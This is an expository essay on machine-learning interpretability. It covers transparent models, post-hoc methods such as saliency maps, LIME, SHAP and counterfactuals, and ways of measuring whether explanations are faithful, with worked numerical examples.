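The researchers also included apartments for which the models made a bad mistake. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Surprisingly, people who could see that weight corrected the prediction less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the country, gave the same result.

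The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In a fourth, it returned only for people who weren't warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the weights had probably overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

The study tested members of the public on one task with one kind of model, so doctors or data scientists might behave differently. Transparency did help the researchers. They invented the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model's weights and seeing where it would go wrong, which would have been harder with a black box. Transparency seems more useful to someone looking for a model's faults than to someone using the model.

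### Does transparency amount to understanding?

Räz asks what makes simple models interpretable and finds no single answer. People understand a linear model through its formula. One more year of age, for example, changes the prediction by the same amount for everyone, so a reader who knows how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere. A tree divides people into groups and gives each group a prediction, and a reader can't work out one group's prediction from another's. The only functions that both a linear model and a tree can represent are those that predict the same number for every input.

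Räz identifies four things that generally make a model harder to understand: more inputs, larger size, more complicated curves for single features, and more interactions between features. These four do not combine into one score. A small tree can contain interactions among several features and still be easy to read, because each interaction is a sequence of yes-or-no questions.

This supports Lipton's view that interpretability is several things, but Räz rejects the conclusion that it is "ill-defined". Mathematicians prove theorems by many methods and can still tell whether a particular proof is correct. Similarly, people can say clearly what they understand about a particular decision tree or linear model.

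Räz also replies to the point about fragile weights, arguing that the flu example concerns what people can learn about the world with a model, not whether they understand the model itself. The distinction is useful, because a reader can understand both flu equations completely and still not know whether vaccination works. But it does not make the problem less important in practice. The hospital in the pneumonia case needed to know both that its model gave asthma patients a low risk and that the low risk depended on their treatment.

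Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. Calling a model interpretable assumes a reader, often one with technical training and knowledge of the subject. They cite a study in which people who could see a full decision tree tended to pick the feature in its first question as the most important, which is not necessarily correct.

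Sokol and Vogt's disagreement with Lipton is partly over words. They call a huge decision tree transparent but not interpretable, whereas Lipton would say it is not transparent in the sense of simulatability. Their point about readers is more substantial, because Lipton's definition refers to "a person" without saying which one. Slack and colleagues found that some people could not follow even a small tree, which suggests that the choice of person matters.

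Sokol and Vogt also question the boundary between transparent models and post-hoc explanations. When a decision tree is too large to read, a program can compare two neighbouring leaves and report the smallest change that would move a person from one to the other. This explanation is post-hoc because it is produced after training, but it accurately describes what the tree does in that case because it comes directly from the tree's tests.

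## Post-hoc interpretability: explaining a model after training

Post-hoc interpretability concerns the second of Lipton's two questions, "what else can the model tell me?" For example, a hospital could use a neural network whose workings no one can follow and still show doctors which symptoms raised a patient's score, or which earlier patients the network treated as most similar.

The main attraction of post-hoc explanation is that it leaves the model unchanged. A hospital that replaces its network with a short list of rules may lose accuracy, but adding explanations to the existing network doesn't affect its predictions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* reports that most methods in the field are post-hoc, and warns that their explanations may not reflect the real basis of a prediction.

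According to Lipton, people are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. The process that produces a doctor's reasons for a diagnosis may be separate from the one that produced the diagnosis.

### The four forms

Lipton illustrates text explanation with a game-playing agent. One model chooses the moves that should earn the most reward, and another turns a description of the game into a sentence about strategy. Developers train the second model to produce the explanations that human players gave, so its output may sound right without describing how the agent chose its move.

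Lipton attributed this system to Samantha Krening and colleagues, but the cited paper describes something different. *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL* (Krening, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) presents an agent that learns to play Mario Bros. from people's explanations and produces none of its own. People told it, for instance, to jump on enemies. Software sorted their sentences into advice and warnings, and the agent tried each piece of advice a set number of times before relying on its own experience.

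Lipton's description also fits *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), which shares two authors with the Mario paper. The researchers asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river without being hit or falling in. They built a set of sentence patterns from 225 of the players' remarks, then trained a neural network on sentences generated from those patterns. For each move, the network received the move and the state of the game before and after it. It had no information about how the agent had picked the move, so two agents that made the same move for different reasons would get the same explanation.

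Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this and called the sentences "rationalizations" because they need not reflect the real decision process. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), added that the technique works for any type of agent. In the 2017 study, 53 adults watched three robots do the same task in the same way. One gave rationalizations, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the rationalizing robot, but since the robots' behavior didn't differ, the ranking measured only how much people liked the explanations.

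To visualize what an image network had learned, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made a picture for each class that it could recognize. They started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to make this quantity as large as possible:

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

S(I) is the network's score for the class when the input is image I. The second term penalizes extreme pixel values, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Unlike training, this procedure changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

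A similar method can start from an ordinary photograph and alter it to strengthen the response of chosen units inside the network. In a case Lipton describes, this made dog faces appear all over the picture, probably because the training data contained so many animals. The altered picture therefore gave a clue about the training data as well as the network.

Lipton's two examples of local explanation are saliency maps and a method called LIME.

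To explain a prediction by example, a program runs the new case through a neural network and records the numbers in a hidden layer. It then finds the training cases whose numbers are closest. If a network rates a tumour as malignant, a doctor could look at the five training tumours with the closest numbers. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. The doctor still has to work out what the tumours have in common, and the network may have grouped them by something irrelevant, such as the scanner that took the pictures.

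Kim and Doshi-Velez also mention influence functions, which estimate how much each training case affected a prediction. A training image can change the network's weights without resembling the new image, so influence functions may pick out different cases than a search for similar images would.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels would change a class score the most if they changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, in which the pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, matter most. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear model can approximate it:

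S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each number in w is a derivative, the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value rises. Making the map takes four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and take the score for the class of interest.
2. Calculate the derivative of that score with respect to every pixel value. One backward pass through the network is enough, using the same procedure that calculates derivatives for the weights during training.
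3. Ignore the signs. In a colour image, keep the largest of the red, green and blue values for each pixel.
4. Draw the results as an image that is brightest where the values are largest.

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the score is x₁² + 3x₂. The derivatives are 2x₁ and 3. If x₁ is 1, they equal 2 and 3, so the second pixel is brighter on the saliency map. If x₁ is 4, they equal 8 and 3, so the first pixel is brighter, even though the model is the same. Lipton similarly warned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas the weights of a linear model apply to every input.

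A bright pixel may also have contributed little to the score. If x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 100, the second pixel contributes 300 of the 316 points, but the first is still brighter. The map shows where a small change would affect the score most, not how much each pixel contributed to it.

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in photographs, although they had trained the network only on labels such as "dog". In a 2013 competition, their method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning system had an error rate of 29.9%, but its developers had trained it on object locations. The maps evidently fell on the right object fairly often, but this does not show that they identified what the network relied on.

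### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single prediction by any classifier, using only the classifier's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
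2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random. In a photograph, this means turning patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, allowing it to use only a few of the parts.

The linear model g is the one that minimizes

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

with no more than K non-zero weights. Here f(z) is the original model's output for copy z, and K is the number of parts that the reader is willing to look at. The weight on each copy is

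π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

For example, a spam filter might give a probability of 0.9 to a message that contains only "free" and "prize". Each word can be kept or removed, so there are four possible copies. D is the number of words missing from a copy, and σ is set to 1.

| Words left in the message | Spam filter's output | Weight on this copy | Linear model's output |
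|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Only "free" | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Only "prize" | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.35 |

The fitted model is

g = −0.35 + 0.67 × free + 0.57 × prize

The fitted model matches the filter well near the original message but gives an impossible negative probability for the empty message, which has little weight in the fit. The user would see two scores as the explanation, 0.67 for "free" and 0.57 for "prize". If σ were so large that all four copies counted equally, the scores would fall to 0.45 and 0.35, even though the filter had not changed. The user therefore needs to know how wide a neighbourhood the scores describe.

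Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The explanations highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. After people removed many of the misleading words, a retrained version scored 88.6% on the original test and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by the original test score would have meant choosing the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

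This is a good case for post-hoc explanation, because the researchers could confirm the fault without LIME by counting words and testing on new data. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in front of snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 12 students suggested snow as a possible cue and ten trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and three trusted it. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, but the change was large.

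Ribeiro and colleagues also described two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of greyed-out patches will explain why, because the colour is everywhere. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well, though a program can measure the fit and report it to the user.

### Shapley values and the missing 9

Kim and Doshi-Velez used a puzzle in their tutorial to show why it is difficult to divide a prediction among its features. A bookseller's total is the product of an exchange rate, the price of a book and the number of books bought. The total was 4 × 1 × 3 = 12 in 2016 and 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 in 2017. The puzzle is to work out how much of the increase of 28 is due to each factor.

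An obvious method is to change one factor at a time and leave the others at their 2016 values. Changing only the exchange rate adds 3, changing only the price adds 12, and changing only the number of books adds 4. These add up to 19, which leaves 9 unexplained, as Kim and Doshi-Velez pointed out on their slide ("Where is my 9?").

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method changes the factors to their 2017 values one at a time and records how much each change adds. Since these amounts depend on the order of the changes, it repeats the process for every possible order and averages the amounts for each factor.

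| Order of changes | Added by exchange rate | Added by price | Added by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate, price, number | 3 | 15 | 10 |
| Rate, number, price | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Price, rate, number | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Price, number, rate | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Number, rate, price | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Number, price, rate | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 5.33 | 15.83 | 6.83 |

Every row adds up to 28, and so do the averages. The general formula for feature i, when there are d features, is

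φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the features other than i. v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their new values, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factorial factor is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The missing 9 comes from factors changing together. Changing the rate and the price together adds 3 more than the sum of changing each alone. The extra amount is 1 for the rate and the number, and 4 for the price and the number. Changing all three adds a further 1. Shapley averaging splits each of these amounts equally among the factors involved, so the exchange rate gets 3 + 3/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 5.33.

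But nothing in the multiplication says that the split should be equal. Other rules give other answers.

| Rule | Exchange rate | Price | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one factor from its 2016 value | 3 | 12 | 4 | 19 |
| Return one factor from its 2017 value to 2016 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 38 |
| Shapley value | 5.33 | 15.83 | 6.83 | 28 |
| Banzhaf value | 5.25 | 15.75 | 6.75 | 27.75 |
| Divide 28 in the ratio 3:12:4 | 4.42 | 17.68 | 5.89 | 28 |

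The Banzhaf value, also from game theory, is the average of what a factor adds to each combination of the other factors, with every combination weighted equally. For the exchange rate, that is the average of 3, 6, 4 and 8.

The total is a product of three numbers, and that formula fully describes the model. It doesn't determine who should get the 9, because that depends on how we choose to share credit. Shapley values settle this by a convention, which adds no information about the model beyond the formula.

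The best defence of the convention is that only Shapley values meet four reasonable requirements. The scores must add up to the total change. Two features that have the same effect in every combination must get the same score, and a feature that never has any effect must get zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs. The last requirement is convenient for a random forest, because the forest's scores are then the averages of its trees' scores.

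However, the requirements themselves need to be justified. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that Shapley values are the unique answer only when all the requirements are imposed together, and that dropping one allows other ways of dividing credit. Banzhaf values do not add up to 28. Dividing the credit in the ratio 3:12:4 does add up to 28 but breaks the rule about sums of models, though a bookseller might reasonably prefer that division anyway.

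### From Shapley values to SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built Shapley values into a method called SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations". SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and the prediction for one person among the person's features. For a linear model with independent features, the score of each feature is

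φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

There are no interactions to share out in this case, so most people would probably accept the result without needing the theory.

For other models, SHAP has to calculate what the prediction would be if some features were missing. Most models cannot run with missing features, so SHAP fills in the missing values and averages the outputs. The scores can change depending on how it fills in those values.

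Suppose a hospital records fever in two columns that always agree, and half its patients have a fever. A model outputs 1 for fever and 0 otherwise, using only the first column. Its average output is 0.5, so for a patient with a fever, the explanation has to divide the other 0.5 between the two columns. Lundberg and Lee handle a missing feature by averaging the model's output over patients who match on the known features. Either column alone is then enough to predict an output of 1, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the second.

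The alternative is to fill in missing features from patients chosen at random, as if the columns were independent. Lundberg and Lee use this as an approximation. The first column then gets 0.5 and the second gets zero, which matches the model. But this means running the model on impossible patients who have a fever in one column and not in the other.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, concluded that such choices make the uniqueness result meaningless, because different versions of the method give very different answers. They proposed a version that compares the input with one fixed baseline and has its own uniqueness proof, but someone still has to choose the baseline. If the bookseller uses a baseline of zero for every factor, the total is zero until all three have their 2017 values, so each gets 13.33 and the price no longer stands out.

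Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline and the treatment of missing features along with the scores. That seems right, because the scores mean little to someone who does not know these settings. A bank that uses the same settings for every customer can compare scores between customers.

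Calculating exact Shapley values is also slow, because d features form 2ᵈ combinations, which is over a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, fits a linear model to a sample of combinations, as LIME does. It replaces LIME's distance weights with

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)]

where m is the number of features present and C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m features out of d. The fit must also match the outputs exactly when no features or all features are present. If the program uses every combination, the result equals the Shapley values. For the bookseller, the six mixed combinations all get a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives 5.33, 15.83 and 6.83 again.

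Lundberg and Lee criticized LIME for choosing its weights by rule of thumb, and reported that SHAP agreed better with the explanations people gave in user studies. This agreement is a good reason to adopt SHAP as a convention for dividing credit among input features, but it is not evidence about what happens inside a model.

### Counterfactual explanations

Lipton's list does not include counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. For an input x, a program searches for another input x′ that minimizes

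distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = the desired output

The Florida rule list would predict no arrest for the 22-year-old man with two prior offences if he had only one prior offence, or if he were 24. The first change is smaller if one offence counts as much as one year of age, but the second is smaller if an offence counts as much as five years. A program could find both changes by trying different inputs, even if the rules were secret.

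*Methods Overview* describes counterfactuals as well suited to justifying individual predictions because they report the model's actual outputs, whereas LIME and SHAP add a layer of estimation. If a lender tells an applicant that an extra $2,000 of income would have secured the loan, anyone with access to the model can check by rerunning it with the higher income.

In discussing a proposed European right to explanation, Lipton wrote that useful explanations would have to make claims that people could prove false and give them a way to contest the decision. A counterfactual meets the first requirement but helps less with the second, because the applicant learns where the limit was but not why the lender put it there. The same decision usually has many counterfactuals, and the lender may choose which one to disclose.

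### Local or global, model-specific or model-agnostic

Post-hoc methods also differ in scope and in the access they need. A local method explains one prediction, while a global method describes the model's overall behaviour. A model-agnostic method works with any model because it needs only inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method needs access to the internals of a particular kind of model.

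| Method | Scope | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a class | Global | The network's derivatives |
| Saliency map | Local | The network's derivatives |
| Most similar cases | Local | Numbers from a hidden layer |
| LIME | Local | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Local | Outputs |
| Counterfactual | Local | Outputs |
| Permutation importance | Global | Outputs and correct answers |

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among all the patients in a dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. A feature can matter little by this measure and still decide the outcome for one patient, for example if it records a rare allergy.

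People can also use local explanations to understand a model as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that selects a few predictions whose LIME explanations together cover as many important features as possible. Users chose the better of the two newsgroup classifiers more often with this selection than with a random one.

*A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) sorts methods in much the same way, first by whether they show what a model has learned or why it gave a particular output, and then by whether they are model-specific. It lists SHAP as model-specific because it is referring to the version used on tree ensembles. Kernel SHAP works on any model, so the label applies to that tree version and not to SHAP in general.

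Model-agnostic methods are convenient for an organization that expects to change its model. A bank could replace a neural network with boosted trees and keep producing the same kind of report. But these methods cannot reveal how a model computes its output. If a short rule list and a huge network gave the same output for every input, LIME would produce the same explanation for both, apart from random variation in its sampling.

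Saliency maps have the same limitation, even though computing them requires access to the network, because a derivative depends only on how the score responds to the input. Two networks that calculate the same scores in different ways will produce the same maps. Searching for cases with similar hidden-layer activations could distinguish the networks. Lipton accepted that the line between post-hoc interpretability and transparency is not absolute, because some analyses of trained models are meant to determine what their parameters mean.

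## Faithful and plausible explanations

Lipton's warning about post-hoc explanations depends on a difference between two qualities. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the model's output, and plausible if the people who read it find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confuse the two. An explanation can have either one without the other:

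- Faithful and plausible: the Florida rule list predicts arrest for a man of 22 with two prior offences, and the explanation quotes the rule about his age and record. The model applied exactly that rule, and most people would find it sensible.
- Faithful but not plausible: Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on images of circles, squares and crosses. Their explanations marked the pixels that a tree had tested, which looked like a few dots scattered across the image.
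- Plausible but not faithful: Ehsan and colleagues' Frogger network could give a sensible reason for a move, such as avoiding a car, even if the agent had moved at random.
- Neither: Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random punctuation marks in a text.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds a third quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal such as deciding when to rely on a model.

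### Fidelity, completeness and correct predictions

Fidelity is how often a simpler stand-in model gives the same outputs as the model it explains. If a short decision tree agrees with a neural network on 95 of 100 patients, its fidelity is 95%. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that some researchers use "completeness" as another synonym for faithfulness.

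It is more useful to keep "completeness" for whether an explanation covers everything that mattered. Telling the man of 22 that his prior offences counted would be true but incomplete, because his age counted too. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, make completeness part of faithfulness by requiring an explanation to highlight "all and only" the relevant elements. (GNNs are graph neural networks, which take networks of connected items as input.)

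A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong prediction. If a classifier labels a husky as a wolf because of the snow behind it, a faithful explanation points to the snow. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) measured faithfulness separately for questions that a model answered correctly and incorrectly. On one test with images, its method scored 0.603 for correct answers and 0.591 for incorrect ones, so the explanations were almost as faithful when the model was wrong.

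### A surrogate that always agrees and is still wrong

A surrogate can have perfect fidelity, matching a model's output on every record, and still be unfaithful to how the model decides. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone who has missed a payment and ignores everything else. The bank sends a warning letter to every customer who misses a payment and to nobody else. An analyst who cannot see inside the model builds a surrogate that refuses anyone who received a letter. The surrogate matches the model on all of the bank's records, but it uses a feature the model ignores.

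| Missed a payment (A) | Received a letter (B) | Model | Surrogate | In the records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| No | No | Approve | Approve | Yes |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Approve | No |
| No | Yes | Approve | Refuse | No |

The surrogate matches the model's decision for every customer in the records but is based on the wrong feature. A refused customer who believed its explanation might waste time trying to get the letter withdrawn. To expose the mistake, the analyst can take a customer who missed a payment and change only B. The model still refuses the loan, but the surrogate now approves it. The analyst has to test a kind of customer the bank has never had, because more ordinary records would not reveal the mistake.

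*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates similar cases with language models. In its example, one edit makes a copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France, and a different edit makes another copy treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer "no" when asked if Paris is the capital, but an explanation faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other.

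According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether this assumption is true. The bank and the edited language models show that the assumption is unsafe when researchers compare predictions on only a limited set of inputs.

### Human approval and degrees of faithfulness

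Jacovi and Goldberg argue in an opinion piece that human approval should play no part in judging faithfulness. People who need an explanation do not already understand the model, so they can judge only whether the explanation sounds right. Comparing an explanation with the words that people marked as important has the same problem, because those marks show how a person would do the task.

They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a heat map that highlights random punctuation when the model's answer is wrong and random meaningful words when it is right. Users would tend to trust the answers with better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

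This argument against relying on approval is convincing, but people sometimes know what a model uses. Someone who has built a small decision tree or edited a fact in a language model can check an explanation against that knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test supposedly interpretable models too, since calling a model "inherently interpretable" does not prove that its explanations are faithful.

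Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Researchers kept finding counterexamples to one method after another, and Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue, because an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong about some inputs. They thought it more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or group of inputs. It might be faithful enough for film reviews, for instance, but not for question answering. This seems right for large networks, though the rule that applied to the man of 22 is an exact explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg did not say how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

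### Removing the highlighted features, or keeping only those

A common pair of tests works as follows:

1. Record the model's score for its original prediction.
2. Remove the highlighted features and run the model again. The fall in the score is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a large fall is good.
3. Return to the original input and remove everything except the highlighted features. The fall in the score is the explanation's sufficiency, and a small fall is good.

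The spam filter from the LIME example gave 0.9 to a message containing "free" and "prize", 0.3 to "free" alone and 0.2 to "prize" alone. If an explanation highlights only "free", removing that word lowers the score by 0.7, which is a good result because it shows that "free" mattered. But keeping only "free" lowers the score by 0.6, which is a poor result because it shows that "free" was not enough to produce the high score. The explanation is misleading if it implies otherwise.

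Removing a feature can also fail to show that it mattered. If a lender penalizes applicants who have either of two problems, and an applicant has both, removing one leaves the penalty in place. An explanation can also highlight too much and still do well on both tests, as it would if it highlighted a whole message when most of the words in it were irrelevant.

Azzolin and colleagues proved that several removal measures for graph networks are unaffected by irrelevant connections in an explanation. They suggested deleting a fixed number of the highlighted connections instead of all or a random share of them. In one experiment, when they expanded an explanation from the top 30% of connections to the top 90%, an older measure rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

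Many researchers remove features one at a time, starting with the most important, and average the drops in the score. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) showed in *Normalized AOPC* why comparing different models this way is risky. Each model below has four features, all equal to 1, and the explanation lists its true weights.

| Model | Total fall after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
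| 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but the second model gets a better result because it relies mainly on one feature. Interactions between features can have an even larger effect. The worst removal order gave 0.65 for a model that needs both features in a pair, while the best order gave only 0.6 for a similar model that needs one feature from each pair.

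Edin and colleagues proposed rescaling each result between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input. Finding those values exactly requires trying every order in which the features can be removed, which is nearly 480 million orders for 12 features, so they used an approximation for longer texts. Rescaling sometimes changed which model appeared most faithful. Edin and colleagues identified eleven earlier studies that had compared models without rescaling.

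Both tests also assume that the model treats altered inputs much like natural ones. But a photograph with grey patches may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues examined this problem with their decision trees, using four measures. They took 1 to be a perfect score on three of them, and the fourth had a different scale.

| Measure | Shapes on black backgrounds | Shapes on textured backgrounds |
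|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate compare the importance of altered pixels with the change in the output. Region perturbation removes areas in order of importance and averages the resulting drops in the output. Blacking out a shape on a black background leaves a fairly normal image, but doing so on a textured background leaves a visible hole. Results on two of the three measures dropped sharply when the backgrounds were textured, which supports the researchers' view that unfamiliar inputs distort the measures.

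They concluded that current measures are too unreliable for real use. The experiment does not fully justify this, because Edin and colleagues' linear models show that even a perfect explanation may be unable to score 1 on a measure like region perturbation. The explanations marked the right pixels, but the researchers also had to choose how much importance to give each pixel.

A procedure called ROAR retrains the model after removing features, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar, but this tests a new model. If the bank deleted its records of missed payments and retrained, the new model could use the letters and be just as accurate, which would wrongly suggest that missed payments had not mattered to the old one.

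The amount of information removed can also affect the result. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual tests can unfairly penalize some methods because the amount of information lost varies, and proposes a correction for the expected loss.

### Predicting what happens when the input changes

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to make predictions. For an explanation that gives each feature a score, one such measure is

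infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here f is the model, x is the input, φ is the list of feature scores and I is the amount subtracted from each feature. The tester multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results to get the predicted fall in the output. The rest of the formula compares the prediction with the actual fall, so zero is a perfect result.

In the bank example, 1 stands for "yes" and "refuse", and one customer missed a payment and received a letter. The surrogate's explanation scores the missed payment 0 and the letter 1. If the tester changes one feature at a time, this explanation has an infidelity of 1 and the correct explanation has 0. If the tester always changes the two features together, both explanations have an infidelity of 0, so the measure can expose the mistake only if the tester tries the right changes. The measure also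 assumes that the effects of features add up, which makes it less suitable for models with strong interactions.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses simpler rules. Changing the highest-scoring feature should affect the output more than changing the lowest-scoring one by the same amount, and changing a feature with a score near zero should make little difference. When two models have different top features, each should respond more to its own top feature than to the other's. An explanation of the bank's model that named the letter would break these rules.

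Testers can check whether a written explanation is faithful by adding a word to the input. If the answer changes and the explanation does not mention the new word, they count the explanation as unfaithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that a language model's explanations imply influenced its answers with the concepts that did.

In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output. Zaman and Srivastava subtract the accuracy of predictions made without the explanation from the accuracy with it. They call the difference simulatability, a word Lipton uses for a person's ability to work through the model by hand. An unfaithful explanation can still score well if its wording reveals the output.

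### Whether the measures agree

Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work which found that popular measures correlated only weakly with each other and that a method ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. They advise researchers to use several measures and report any disagreements.

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) proved that, for graph networks, changing how a faithfulness test alters the input can sometimes move the score from one end of the scale to the other. In their experiment, it also changed the ranking of three models. One model led another 85 to 83 under one kind of alteration but trailed it 86 to 88 under another. These gaps were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the rankings. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) reported that most faithfulness measures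 can fail to detect explanations unrelated to how a graph network reaches its decision.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) compared methods for finding which parts of a supplied text influenced a language model's answer. Two measures ranked the methods in much the same order, but a third ranked them differently. The two that agreed both tended to favour methods that leave out one part of the text at a time, so their agreement may come from a shared assumption.

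Zaman and Srivastava instead used their edited language models to check measures of faithfulness against known answers. A measure succeeded if it scored the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, so guessing would succeed half the time. None of the seven measures consistently beat guessing across two models and four tasks. The most reliable beat it in five of the eight tests. A few had success rates near zero, but these gave only yes-or-no results, and ties counted as failures. The edits also did not always work, which makes the results less certain.

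Shanklin and colleagues think that measures often disagree because they test different claims. They built a model with four features and an output of 20, and compared three explanations of it. The removal and keep-only tests used each explanation's two highest-scoring features.

| Feature scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Fall when keeping only the top two (low is good) | Fall when removing the top two (high is good) |
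|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The scores in the top row correctly predict what happens when any single feature changes, but the two highest-scoring features alone give little support to the output. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should choose a measure based on how people will use the explanation.

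They apply this to American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, fixing the error would lower the score by 4, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

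## The argument that post-hoc explanations mislead

Lipton's warning takes up one short paragraph near the end of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. It cautions against accepting post-hoc explanations blindly, especially when developers optimize them to satisfy people's subjective demands. The paragraph reports no experiment and relies on an argument and an analogy. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

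1. A post-hoc explanation need not reflect the mechanism that produced the output.
2. Developers who shape explanations to satisfy an audience are selecting them for plausibility.
3. Readers cannot tell a plausible explanation from a faithful one just by reading it.
4. A post-hoc explanation can therefore mislead its readers, whether or not anyone intends it to.

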